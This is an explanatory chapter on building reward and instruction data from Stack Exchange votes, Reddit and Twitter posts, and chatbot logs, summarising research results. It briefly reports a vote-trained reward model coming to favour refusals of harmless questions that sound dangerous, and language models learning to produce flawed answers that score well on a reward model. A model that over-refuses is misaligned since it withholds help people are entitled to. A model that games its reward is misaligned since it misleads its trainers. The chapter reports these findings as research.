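Mathematics threads were nearly as useful as the whole of Stack Exchange, even though the tests included ordinary conversation and safety. This suggests that some preferences carry over between fields. Readers of proofs and readers of cooking advice may both want complete, relevant answers. But all Stack Exchange sites share the same rules, layout and moderation, and the different results for Reddit and Quora show that the forum matters. The carry-over may therefore be partly due to what Stack Exchange sites have in common, rather than to preferences that people share in general.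 Wang and colleagues also tested only programming, mathematics and a mixture of everything else, so their result is weak evidence about medicine or law in particular.

Researchers gathered about 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, testing them repeatedly during training. The effect of training on more votes depended on what the test measured.

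Models of every size got steadily better at detecting flawed answers, such as fluent responses with an inserted factual error or well-written ones that did not answer the question. This is useful in a reward model, because a language model trained on its scores will otherwise learn to write flawed answers that score well.

Choosing the correct answer to questions in mathematics, programming and science was harder. The smallest model did not improve on any of the six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on some and got worse on others, and only the largest improved on all of them. Votes evidently contain information about correctness, but a small model learns little of it.

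Training on more votes did not improve agreement with subjective taste at any model size. Wang and colleagues measured agreement against the choices of chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Length partly explains this result. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of the held-out pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. The second figure rose with training while the first held steady, so the model gradually stopped treating length as a sign of quality. Chatbot users and GPT-4 often favour longer or more heavily formatted responses, so a model that no longer favours length agrees with them less.

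When the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one. More votes still didn't help, and the researchers did not determine why.

A model may also disagree with a crowd because the crowd is wrong. One test pair concerns the claim that if *a* divides *b* and *c* divides *d*, then *a* + *c* divides *b* + *d*. The chatbot user preferred a response with an invalid proof of the claim. The model trained on votes gave a higher score to the other response, which contained a counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13).

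The votes were also useful as a first stage of training, as Askell and colleagues had found. Wang and colleagues trained their largest model further on 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators. It could tell correct from incorrect solutions to mathematics problems 69.9% of the time without the votes and 77.2% with them. A model trained without the votes but with 800,000 comparisons from another collection scored 79.4%, so on this test the votes gave most of the improvement that the larger collection did. Adding the votes to the 800,000 comparisons raised the score to 83.0% but made little difference on several other tests.

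As training on votes continued, the largest model stayed good at recognising harmful responses, but it increasingly favoured refusing harmless questions that sounded dangerous. That would be a nuisance in medicine, where a parent may need to ask how much paracetamol is too much.

### Why the better answer can lose

A vote records that someone saw an answer, read at least some of it and chose to click. Anything that affects those steps affects the total. Suppose a patient asks about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, and 100 people visit the thread. Reply A, a cheerful anecdote, goes up first. Reply B, which asks which tablets the patient takes, goes up after 60 of the visitors have left. B is the better answer, and 60% of its readers vote for it, compared with 40% of A's readers. But A already has votes when B arrives, so the site shows A first, and only half of the remaining 40 visitors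 scroll down to B. As a result, only 20 of the 100 visitors see the better answer.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Votes from the first 60 visitors | 24 | none |
| Votes from the last 40 visitors | 16 (all 40 read it) | 12 (20 read it) |
| Total | 40 | 12 |

A reward model trained on the resulting pair learns to prefer the anecdote. A filter on vote margin would keep the pair, because a lead of 28 looks decisive. Counting only the votes cast after both replies were up would help, but A would still win by 16 to 12 because of its place on the page. B comes out ahead only when each reply's votes are divided by the number of people who read it, and forums don't normally publish that number.

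Answers posted early have a large advantage on real forums. In 411,604 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's mathematics site, Spangher and colleagues found that the earlier answer scored higher in 67.3% of all pairs and in 76.4% of those that differed by at least five votes. Filtering for wide margins therefore also selects for early posting, which may be one reason it helped *WorldPM* so little. The longer answer scored higher only 52.9% of the time, so length matters much less than timing on this site.

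Early answers may be better than later ones, since experts can be quick. Burghardt and colleagues studied what voters respond to when they vote, using 23 million votes cast up to 2014 in 250 Stack Exchange communities. For each vote, they recorded what the page looked like just beforehand, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the voter would choose. The two strongest predictors were the answer's position on the page and its share of the page's words. The writer's reputation, the number of links and the readability of the text mattered little.

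An answer's age also mattered little once the model accounted for its position on the page. This is compatible with an advantage to posting early, since early answers collect votes that move them up the page, where they collect more. Absolute word count had a slightly negative effect, so voters seem drawn to answers that take up more of the page than their rivals, rather than to long answers as such.

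Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although the answer itself was usually unchanged. The accepted mark therefore attracts votes, so counting it as one vote, as *WorldPM* does, understates its effect. Askers relied on page position and word share even more than voters did. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that this is because voting requires more reputation on the site than asking does. An answer's score and its acceptance were only weakly correlated, at 0.1 to 0.2.

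All these effects grew with the number of answers. Readers faced with a dozen answers may stop comparing them and pick the first or the longest, or late voters may be less careful. The data fit both explanations. Good answers also tend to rise up the page, so the effect of position can't be fully separated from that of quality. Either way, a developer should be warier of votes from long threads, which also supply the most pairs.

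Authors also edit their answers after people have voted, so the text in a training pair may differ from what voters saw. In the mathematics data of Spangher and colleagues, words such as "edit" and "added" were signs of a high-scoring answer, so a reward model could learn to score answers higher for containing them.

### Correcting the votes

One approach is to model how votes accumulate and estimate what they would have been on a fairer page. Lee, Jin and Mimno (2016) do this in *Beyond Exchangeability*. In their model a visitor first picks an answer to judge, with a probability that depends on its place on the page. The visitor then votes it up with probability

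$$P(\text{upvote}) = \sigma(q + \lambda r + \mu s + \nu u)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turned score gaps into probabilities in the Bradley-Terry loss. The number $q$ is the answer's underlying quality, which the method tries to recover. The shares of earlier votes that were positive and negative are $r$ and $s$, and $u$ is the answer's length relative to the others. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ describe how strongly a community follows earlier votes, and $\nu$ describes the taste for length on that question.

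In an invented example, $\lambda$ is 1, $\mu$ is −1 and $\nu$ is 0. An answer of middling quality, with $q$ at 0, then has a 73% chance of an upvote if all its earlier votes were positive and a 27% chance if they were all negative. The method gives more weight to a vote against the trend than to a vote with it. If an answer gets three upvotes and then three downvotes, the first downvote counts heavily because that visitor had to disagree with every earlier voter.

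Lee and colleagues tested the method on 82 Stack Exchange forums and on Amazon reviews. They checked whether answers with higher estimated quality also drew friendlier comments. The estimates matched the comments more closely than the site's display order did, with less than half the average error. This is encouraging, but friendly comments show that readers liked an answer, not that it was right. The method also needs the order in which votes arrived, so it won't work on a dataset that contains only final totals.

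A simpler approach is to choose pairs or groups of answers that are alike in the ways that distort votes. Spangher and colleagues matched high- and low-scoring mathematics answers on position, date and the likely popularity of their question. After matching, the year of posting and the length of the answer predicted the label no better than chance, while the words of the answer still predicted it. Selecting answers this way leaves less data. On the same site, the strict filter that keeps only pairs in which the later answer won would discard about two thirds of pairs.

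A developer can also filter the data with an existing reward model, dropping pairs in which the model scores the lower-voted answer higher. Wang and colleagues found that this raised the RewardBench score of Quora data from 69.0 to 85.4, about the level of Stack Exchange, but added only half a point on Stack Exchange data. They argue against the practice because it replaces the community's preferences with the reward model's. That concern is strongest in a specialised field, where filtering with a general reward model may remove the judgements that make the field's votes useful. For a forum as noisy as Quora, the gain may still justify filtering.

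### Accepted answers, votes and expert decisions

An accepted answer, a high score and an expert's choice all record preferences, but they come from different people with different reasons. Spangher and colleagues asked how much of each kind of preference people can put into words. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, programming, law and academic research, along with outcomes such as winning votes, passing a gatekeeper like a journal editor, or winning a prize.

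The researchers built three predictors for each outcome. The first used only checks that a program can perform. The second added criteria written in plain words, such as whether every step of a proof follows, and a language model graded the texts against them. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes, so it could pick up qualities that nobody had stated. The researchers call what the third adds an articulability gap. It may reflect tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily explain, although they don't claim that it does.

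Each predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen successful text above an unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The last column below shows the second predictor's margin over 0.5 divided by the third's. A bounty is a reward of reputation points that a user offers for a good answer and awards to one of the answers.

| Outcome | Stated criteria | Full model | Share that criteria capture |
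|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, accepted by asker | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Mathematics, bounty | 0.714 | 0.738 | 90% |
| Mathematics, votes | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Programming, accepted by asker | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Programming, bounty | 0.787 | 0.811 | 92% |
| Programming, votes | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% |

Across 28 outcomes in all seven fields, stated criteria captured the most of the preference when experts picked a few winners from a pool, and the least when a crowd voted. The share that criteria missed also tended to grow with the number of people involved in a decision. In academic research, criteria captured 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61% for conference acceptance and 58% for citations. The table shows that the tendency holds for mathematics but not for programming. Where votes contain something that the criteria miss, a reward model trained on the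 votes can learn what a written checklist can't capture.

None of the predictors is very accurate, least of all for accepted mathematics answers. An asker's choice evidently depends on much that isn't in the text, such as what the asker already knew. Some of the full model's success also comes from circumstances that leave traces in the text. When the researchers removed the influence of 36 such factors, including an answer's position and the number of competing answers, the score of a text-only version fell from 0.644 to 0.579 for acceptance and from 0.654 to 0.578 for votes, losing about half of its lead over guessing. The correction is deliberately severe, and it would also remove the effect of real quality if good answerers tend to post first.

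Programs that tried to check whether mathematics answers were correct barely predicted acceptance, scoring at most 0.55. Programs can do little with an informal proof, so these low scores don't show that askers are indifferent to correctness. The stated criteria that best predicted acceptance included "every step follows".

### Communities differ

Pooling votes from many communities assumes that they want similar things. The small differences between *WorldPM*'s training sites support this assumption for broad qualities such as staying on topic. But Lee and colleagues found that 83 communities differed considerably in how strongly users were drawn to answers at the top of the page and how readily they voted with the majority.

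Users of the forum for theoretical computer science looked well beyond the top answers but tended to agree with earlier votes. Users of the more practical mathematics and physics forums concentrated on the top answers. On forums about religion, users read widely and were happy to disagree. A vote against the majority therefore means less in a community that argues a lot. The same correction for page position will also not suit every forum.

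Communities also enforce different standards. Spangher and colleagues tried to predict which posts moderators would remove from nine Reddit communities, and stated criteria worked substantially better within each community than across all nine at once. These are moderators' decisions and not votes, but they show that a single pooled model can miss differences between communities. For example, a post that suits a forum for horror stories may break the rules of a forum about books.

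### When popularity tracks correctness

Votes are most likely to reflect correctness when readers can test an answer, for example by running code or following a proof. Stack Exchange has many such readers, as well as moderation and a reputation threshold for voting, which may explain why its votes trained better reward models than Reddit's or Quora's. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on Stack Exchange votes picked the correct answer only 62% of the time.

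Readers get much weaker feedback on medical advice. Someone who takes ibuprofen for a sore back feels better within the hour and may well return to upvote the advice. Ibuprofen can also damage the kidneys, but the damage develops without obvious symptoms, and the few people affected are unlikely to connect it with a forum post. The votes therefore reflect the pain relief but not the kidney risk, which a pharmacist would ask about first. Legal advice has a similar problem, because a badly drafted clause may do no harm until a dispute years later.

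That argument is an inference from how people get feedback, and there is little evidence to test it. Spangher and colleagues collected votes on 4,192 answers from Stack Exchange's law site but did not report how well any predictor did on them. A developer who wants to use votes from a specialist forum can first ask practitioners to judge a few hundred pairs of answers without seeing the scores. If they often prefer the less popular answer, the votes may still help train a model to write answers that patients or clients find clear and helpful, but the developer will need another source of data on which answers are correct.

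## Posts, reviews and chat logs as training material

User-generated content is text that people post online for their own purposes, such as reviews, blog posts, chat messages and forum answers. Much of it has no useful votes, but developers can still use it, most simply by training a model to imitate the posts. They can also keep the posts as reference answers and grade the model's own responses against them. Conversations with chatbots are useful too, because a user's next message often shows what was wrong with the last response.

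### Imitating posts

A model that undergoes continued pretraining on posts learns their length and tone as well as their content. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of training on low-quality posts. "Brain rot" is slang for what too much trivial online content supposedly does to people.

The researchers started from a million public posts on Twitter/X and defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Under the content definition, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into high quality and junk, where junk included clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasting about a perfect life. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time.

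Each set held 1.22 million tokens, far fewer than the hundreds of millions or billions in the medical studies described earlier. Xing and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on each set. They then fine-tuned every model on 5,000 general instruction examples, so that none would fail the tests merely because it had lost the ability to answer. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, the most strongly affected model, under the engagement definition. It includes two further controls, a random sample of posts and ordinary web text. Higher scores are better in the first two columns, but in the last they mean riskier responses to harmful requests.

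| Training text | Science questions, reasoning step by step | Finding information in long texts | Risk on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web text | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Short, popular posts did the most damage on every measure. However, the long posts are an extreme comparison, since nobody would collect only long posts by accident. Random posts are closer to what a developer would get by downloading the site. They caused about three quarters of the loss on long texts, so most of that loss came from training on tweets in general. On the science questions, random posts did no more harm than web text, while popular posts lowered scores by about ten points more.

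Popularity seems to matter separately from length. Training on posts selected only for being short left the model's science score 10 points below that of a matching control, while the gap was 16.6 points for posts selected only for popularity. After training on short, popular posts, 75% of the model's wrong answers came with no reasoning, compared with 30% after training on posts that were merely short. The popular posts were angrier and more negative than the control posts, but the study doesn't establish which of their features caused the damage.

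Posts classed as junk by their content had weaker effects. They lowered Llama's science score from 76.6 to 67.7 and its long-text score from 93.8 to 86.2, but barely changed its responses to harmful requests. Replacing a fifth of the junk with good posts removed nearly all of the loss on both tests.

Other models were less affected. Qwen3 4B, the newest of the four, scored 86.4 on the science questions after training on short, popular posts and 90.3 after training on the control posts. Its long-text score hardly changed. The paper also reports a rise in "dark traits" on a multiple-choice personality test, but this result deserves some caution. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2 to 76 after training on junk posts, but it also rose to 40 after training on the control posts. Qwen2.5 7B's score stayed at about 1 or below.

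Xing and colleagues repaired only part of the damage by fine-tuning the junk-trained Llama model on up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. At best, the model still trailed the original by 17.3 points on the science questions, 9 on long texts and 17.4 on harmful requests. Further pretraining on clean web text helped less. Training on the junk at a tenth of the learning rate would have prevented much of the harm, leaving the long-text score at 87.6 instead of 71.0, though the model also learned less from the posts.

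Xing and colleagues limit their conclusions to Twitter/X and point out that forums such as Reddit contain longer explanations. A pharmacist's three-paragraph reply on a health forum, for example, is very different from a viral joke. The findings are a reason for caution about collecting posts by popularity and training on very short ones, more than about using online discussion in general.

### Posts as reference answers

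A post can also help train a model without the model copying it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people often write posts to share something readers might want to know. Its method, PUGC, treats a post as one person's answer to a question nobody has asked yet.

Suppose a woman blogs that her father took ibuprofen for his back while on water tablets, that his kidneys failed within a week, and that people should always check with a pharmacist first. PUGC would process the post as follows.

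1. A language model turns the post into a question that a reader might ask, such as "Can my father take ibuprofen with his water tablets?"
2. The same model checks whether the post contains enough information to answer the question. If it doesn't, the program discards both.
3. The model in training writes several responses to the question without seeing the post.
4. A judge model scores each response, using the post as the reference answer.
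5. The responses with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair, and the developer trains the model on many such pairs with DPO or a similar method.

The judge was Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training included reference answers. It scored each response eight times to reduce noise. To break ties, the researchers took the shortest of the highest-scoring responses and the longest of the lowest-scoring ones, so that the model being trained would not learn to write needlessly long responses.

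The method was applied to 60,000 documents from Dolma, an open pretraining collection. These included web pages, Stack Exchange threads and computer code, so "user-generated" is a loose description. Another model rated each document from 1 to 5 for usefulness, and the main experiment used only those rated 4 or 5.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. All the trained models in the table started from Mistral-7B-Instruct and used DPO with the same judge. UltraFeedback is a widely used collection of questions.

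| Source of the questions | Reference for the judge | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 17.11% |
| UltraFeedback | None | 26.56% |
| Posts | None | 31.12% |
| Posts | The matching post | 35.93% |
| Posts | A random post | 16.74% |

PUGC scored 35.93%, compared with 26.56% for the ordinary method. About half of that lead came from its questions, which resembled the test's questions more closely than UltraFeedback's did. The other half came from letting the judge see the post. Showing the judge a random post instead removed the whole benefit of training, so the content of the matching post mattered.

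A small check against human judgements is consistent with this result. Two graduate students labelled pairs of responses, and Tan and colleagues kept the 191 pairs on which the students agreed. The judge's choices matched the students' on 69% of these pairs with the post as a reference and 63% without it.

The nine-point lead is the largest the paper reports. The lead was 2.0 points with a less thoroughly trained version of Mistral and 2.2 with the newer Mistral-Nemo. The method also depends on its judge. When the researchers replaced Prometheus with Skywork, a reward model that had scored very well on RewardBench but was not trained to use references, the win rate fell to 16.12%, slightly below the untrained model's.

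Tan and colleagues tested the method in one field, using book reviews from Goodreads. GPT-4 Turbo rated the resulting model above all four alternatives, including one trained on the same reviews without references. The model beat the strongest alternative, the version trained on Dolma, by 7 percentage points in win rate. This is encouraging for developers whose field has plenty of reviews but few recorded questions. However, a language model wrote the test questions from book reviews, which favours a model trained on similar questions. The result also may not carry over to fields such as medicine, where advice can be wrong in a way that a judgement about a novel can't.

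Scores fell on three tests that require correct answers, from 43.1 to 41.2 on school mathematics problems, from 18.4 to 17.2 on a set of coding tasks, and from 52.3 to 42.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Tan and colleagues blame the mathematics and coding results on a shortage of suitable posts and on a judge trained to assess conversation more than reasoning. Responses could also receive higher rewards for repeating a misconception in the reference post, although the paper doesn't test whether this explains the TruthfulQA result.

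### Why poor posts may do less harm as references

Tan and colleagues also trained models on documents rated 2 or 3 for quality, on those rated 4 or 5, and on an unfiltered mixture. Quality made little difference, but adding more documents helped considerably. This seems to conflict with the damage junk posts did to Llama.

The difference may come from how the post is used. When a model learns by imitating a post, the loss rewards it for reproducing every token, so it learns any clumsiness or abruptness along with the facts. When the post is only a reference, the model trains on its own responses, and the post affects which response wins. A judge can still use a badly written post to identify the right one. Even if the blog post about the father's kidneys were misspelt and furious, it could lead a judge to prefer a response that asks about water tablets.

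A wrong reference can still do harm. If the post were the forum anecdote from someone who had taken ibuprofen for six years without trouble, the judge would probably prefer the response that recommends ibuprofen at once. A single rating from 1 to 5 mixes the quality of the writing with the soundness of the content.

The two studies differ too much to prove this explanation. One used very short tweets and the other mostly longer documents. PUGC also discards posts that can't answer a question, a check that many viral tweets would fail. The studies also used different models, tests and definitions of quality. Neither study used the same posts in both ways, which a proper comparison would require.

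### Reading the next message as feedback

Unlike posts, chat logs contain users' reactions to a model's own responses. If a user asks for a chart and then writes "Could you label the y-axis?", the first response evidently lacked a y-axis label. Researchers call this implicit feedback because the user is trying to get a task done, not to rate the response.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for missing information. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

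Classifying the feedback automatically is harder. When GPT-4o-mini sorted every message into praise, negative feedback or neither, it matched the human labels only 55% of the time. Some users also thanked the model for answering requests it should have refused, so a developer who reinforced every praised response would reinforce some harmful ones.

Liu and colleagues tried to use the content of users' complaints as well as the fact that they had complained. They took requests that had led to a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write new responses, either from scratch or using the complaint. They then trained smaller models to imitate these responses. The table gives results for Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat conversations. MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions with follow-ups, while WildBench has longer and more detailed requests from real users.

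| Responses used for training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| To random requests, from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| To requests that drew a complaint, from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| To requests that drew a complaint, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint in training gave the best result on short questions and the worst on detailed requests. One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that this training rewards guessing at unstated wishes. The model sees only the original request for a chart, but it learns to produce the labelled axis that the user asked for later. Such guessing helps when a question is vague but does harm when the user has already specified exactly what they want.

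Training Vicuna by Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, with users' praise and complaints as the labels, lowered its WildBench score to 24.3 with WildChat data and 21.3 with LMSYS data.

### Scoring responses and learning in hindsight

Two studies from 2026 got better results from WildChat. One of them, *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), used the feedback in users' follow-up messages to train a reward model. It found that 82% of these messages expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Liu and colleagues counted much more feedback, partly because they included rephrased requests and questions about missing details.

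Peng and colleagues used a language model to sort each user message into one of five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, with a neutral level for unclear cases. They counted relevant follow-up questions as mildly positive, assuming that an engaged user has received something useful. They also recovered about 12,000 positive examples from neutral messages that were close to positive ones in the same conversation. After discarding the remaining neutral messages, they had 186,000 responses, each rated from 1 to 4.

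The reward model learned to estimate the probability that a response's rating exceeds each level. Its score is

$$R = 1 + P(\text{rating}>1) + P(\text{rating}>2) + P(\text{rating}>3)$$

which equals the average rating it expects. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Unlike the Bradley-Terry scores described earlier, these scores refer to a fixed scale, so a developer can compare them across different requests. They still predict how users will react, so a high score doesn't mean that an answer is medically safe.

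The version with 8 billion parameters scored 86.0% on RewardBench, lower than most of its competitors. But it was the best of the ten models tested at recognising correct answers when style or length favoured the wrong one, scoring 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, compared with 62.8% for the next best model. The same amount of data also produced better reward models when it came from more users.

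The researchers found 572 cases, about 0.3% of the data, in which a user had complained about a justified refusal, and corrected the labels. Without this step, the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring a refusal to a harmful response fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Because so few cases had such a large effect, a developer working with logs from a medical chatbot would need to look for the same problem.

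Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. When the model wrote new responses throughout training and the reward model scored them, Llama's average score on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. With the older reward model ArmoRM, the average reached 60.4 under the same conditions. When the researchers collected all the responses before training, the average reached only 58.6.

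Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did without a reward model. Their method relies on the fact that a model can usually improve its answer once it has seen the user's objection. It measures how the objection changes the probability of each token in the original response:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,o,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

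Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_t$ is a token of the response and $o$ is the user's next message. Training makes a token more likely if $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, suppose a response begins "Yes, ibuprofen is fine", and the patient replies, "But the leaflet for my water tablets warns against it." If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 without that message in its context and 0.1 with it, $A_t$ is about −1.8, and training makes "Yes" a less likely opening. If the patient had changed the subject instead, the two probabilities would be almost equal and training would barely change the probability of "Yes".

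Researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 4B on 14,000 conversations from a subset of WildChat selected because it contained feedback. Qwen3 8B improved on all five tests, by between 0.8 and 2.6 percentage points. Qwen3 4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding questions. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3 8B gained about half as much on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 0.6 points on the difficult questions.

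Kleine Buening and colleagues also tried simply training models to imitate the chatbot responses in the logs. This cut Qwen3 4B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of those responses came from older and weaker models, and users had often complained about them.

### Why the results differ

All three studies used WildChat, so the difference probably comes from how each method used the conversations. For each complaint, Liu and colleagues' main method gave the model one fixed answer to copy, including details the user hadn't originally asked for. *WildReward* pooled many users' reactions into a general standard and applied it to new responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept the original response and adjusted the probability of each token, so the model could learn what to avoid without a replacement to copy.

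Differences in the models probably contributed too. Liu and colleagues trained Vicuna and an early Mistral model, whereas the later studies used Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Olmo 3. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that their method works best when the model can already interpret a follow-up message. No study has compared the three approaches on the same model and tests.

The studies also measured general ability, so they don't show how well the methods would work in a specialised field. The results there would depend heavily on who is writing. A doctor who replies "You haven't asked about her kidney function" is correcting the model from clinical knowledge, but a patient may reply "Great, thanks" to dangerous advice without realising it is dangerous.

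Developers can also record what users do besides writing. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot responses. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. Few patients would agree to have a webcam track their eyes, but developers could record clicks on the copy button that many chatbots have.

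A click on the copy button suggests that the response was useful, but a missing click is weak evidence that it wasn't. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a click as depending on both whether the user likes the response and whether they are inclined to act on it. If 100 people like an answer and 30 of them copy it, a developer who counts every missing click as disapproval would mislabel the other 70.

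### The supply of human posts

All this material depends on people continuing to write it. On Stack Overflow, Stack Exchange's programming site, monthly new questions fell from 108,563 in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to 25,566 in December 2024. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), which gives these figures, treats AI as having sped up the decline, but not as its only cause.

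The questions that remain are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) classified 54,600 Stack Overflow questions and found that basic ones made up about 33% of the total before generative AI and 6.7% three years later. Since the total also fell, this implies that the number of basic questions dropped by roughly 95%. Recent posts may still suit a developer who wants difficult problems, but they contain few examples of how beginners phrase their questions.

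The pattern on Reddit was different. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice, including legal and medical ones, with 90 hobby communities. They estimate that posts to the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, and rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. The main comparison covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, when fewer people were using it.

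Ibrahim and Zaki also explain why estimates of ChatGPT's effect vary so much. They repeated their analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found "effects" as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. Two earlier studies attribute falls of 14% and 25% in Stack Overflow activity to ChatGPT. The total decline is much larger, and its size matters more to someone collecting data than its cause.

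The number of posts could stay steady even as machines write more of them. Ibrahim and Zaki used software that detects machine-written text and estimated that the machine-written share of posts had grown by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. They found no such difference in the comments, where the answers are.

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for machine-written text in 51 large Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024. They found little overall, but the share reached up to 9% in some communities in some months. In the science forum r/askscience, machine-written comments peaked at 6.3% in July 2023. These estimates are deliberately low because they counted only long texts that the detector classified with great confidence.

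Machine-written comments received about as many votes as human ones, so filtering by popularity would not remove them. A developer who wants to be fairly sure that people wrote the text can keep only posts from before November 2022. In medicine, that would exclude discussion of newer drugs and guidelines, such as the 2025 American guideline on blood pressure.

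## Questions and answers written by experts or generated from documents

Instruction data consists of requests paired with responses worth imitating. Experts can write these pairs, or a language model can generate them from the field's documents. The pairs are already in the right form for teaching a model to answer, while forum threads and chat logs need a lot of work first.

### What instruction data teaches

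In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns whatever the responses in its data have in common. If a pharmacist always uses plain words and puts the most important warning first, a model trained on the pharmacist's answers will tend to do the same when answering new questions.

A model can learn when to ask for more information in the same way. The pharmacist's reply about ibuprofen ends by asking which tablets the patient takes, and a model trained on many such replies learns that some requests call for a question. If every response in the data gives advice straight away, the model learns to do that even when it lacks a fact that would change the advice. The data also needs requests that already contain the necessary details, or the model may start asking needless questions. It needs whole conversations too, because a single exchange doesn't show what to do with the patient's answer.

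Instruction data also helps a model use knowledge it already has. Unlike plain documents, it gives the model practice in recalling the clinical knowledge relevant to a patient's question, and this practice may carry over to drugs that the examples never mention.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *LIMA* that alignment takes very few examples. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 examples.

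They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction. From Stack Exchange they kept only top answers with at least ten net votes, and dropped any that were very short, very long or written in the first person. They wrote another 200 examples themselves in a uniform tone and adapted the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

Paid workers then compared the model's responses to 300 requests with those of other models. They judged its responses as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google's Bard's in 58%. The model also did better than the same Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca collection.

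Further tests on a smaller model suggested why so few examples were enough. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the model's average rating by half a point on a six-point scale, and varied questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform ones. Adding more examples of the same kind hardly helped. The large model became much better at extended dialogue when 30 conversations were added to its 1,000 examples. This is encouraging for a clinic that wants its model to ask questions before giving advice, although asking the right clinical questions takes more than conversational skill.

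### Where a thousand examples fall short

The LIMA tests measured whether people liked the answers to general requests. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) used tests with definite answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a particular task. They also had GPT-4o compare the LIMA model's responses with those of the task-specific models, as many studies do when they report win rates.

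| Task and training examples | Correct answers | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, LIMA examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| School mathematics, mathematics examples | 46.5% | 0.24% |
| Questions needing several steps, LIMA examples | 21% | 20% |
| Questions needing several steps, examples of such questions | 36% | 57% |

In mathematics, a developer who relied on win rates would have chosen the worse model. The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong, apparently because its answers read like a helpful chatbot's.

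Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting improved mostly over the first 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands. Accuracy followed a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by $2^{1/5}$, or about 1.15.

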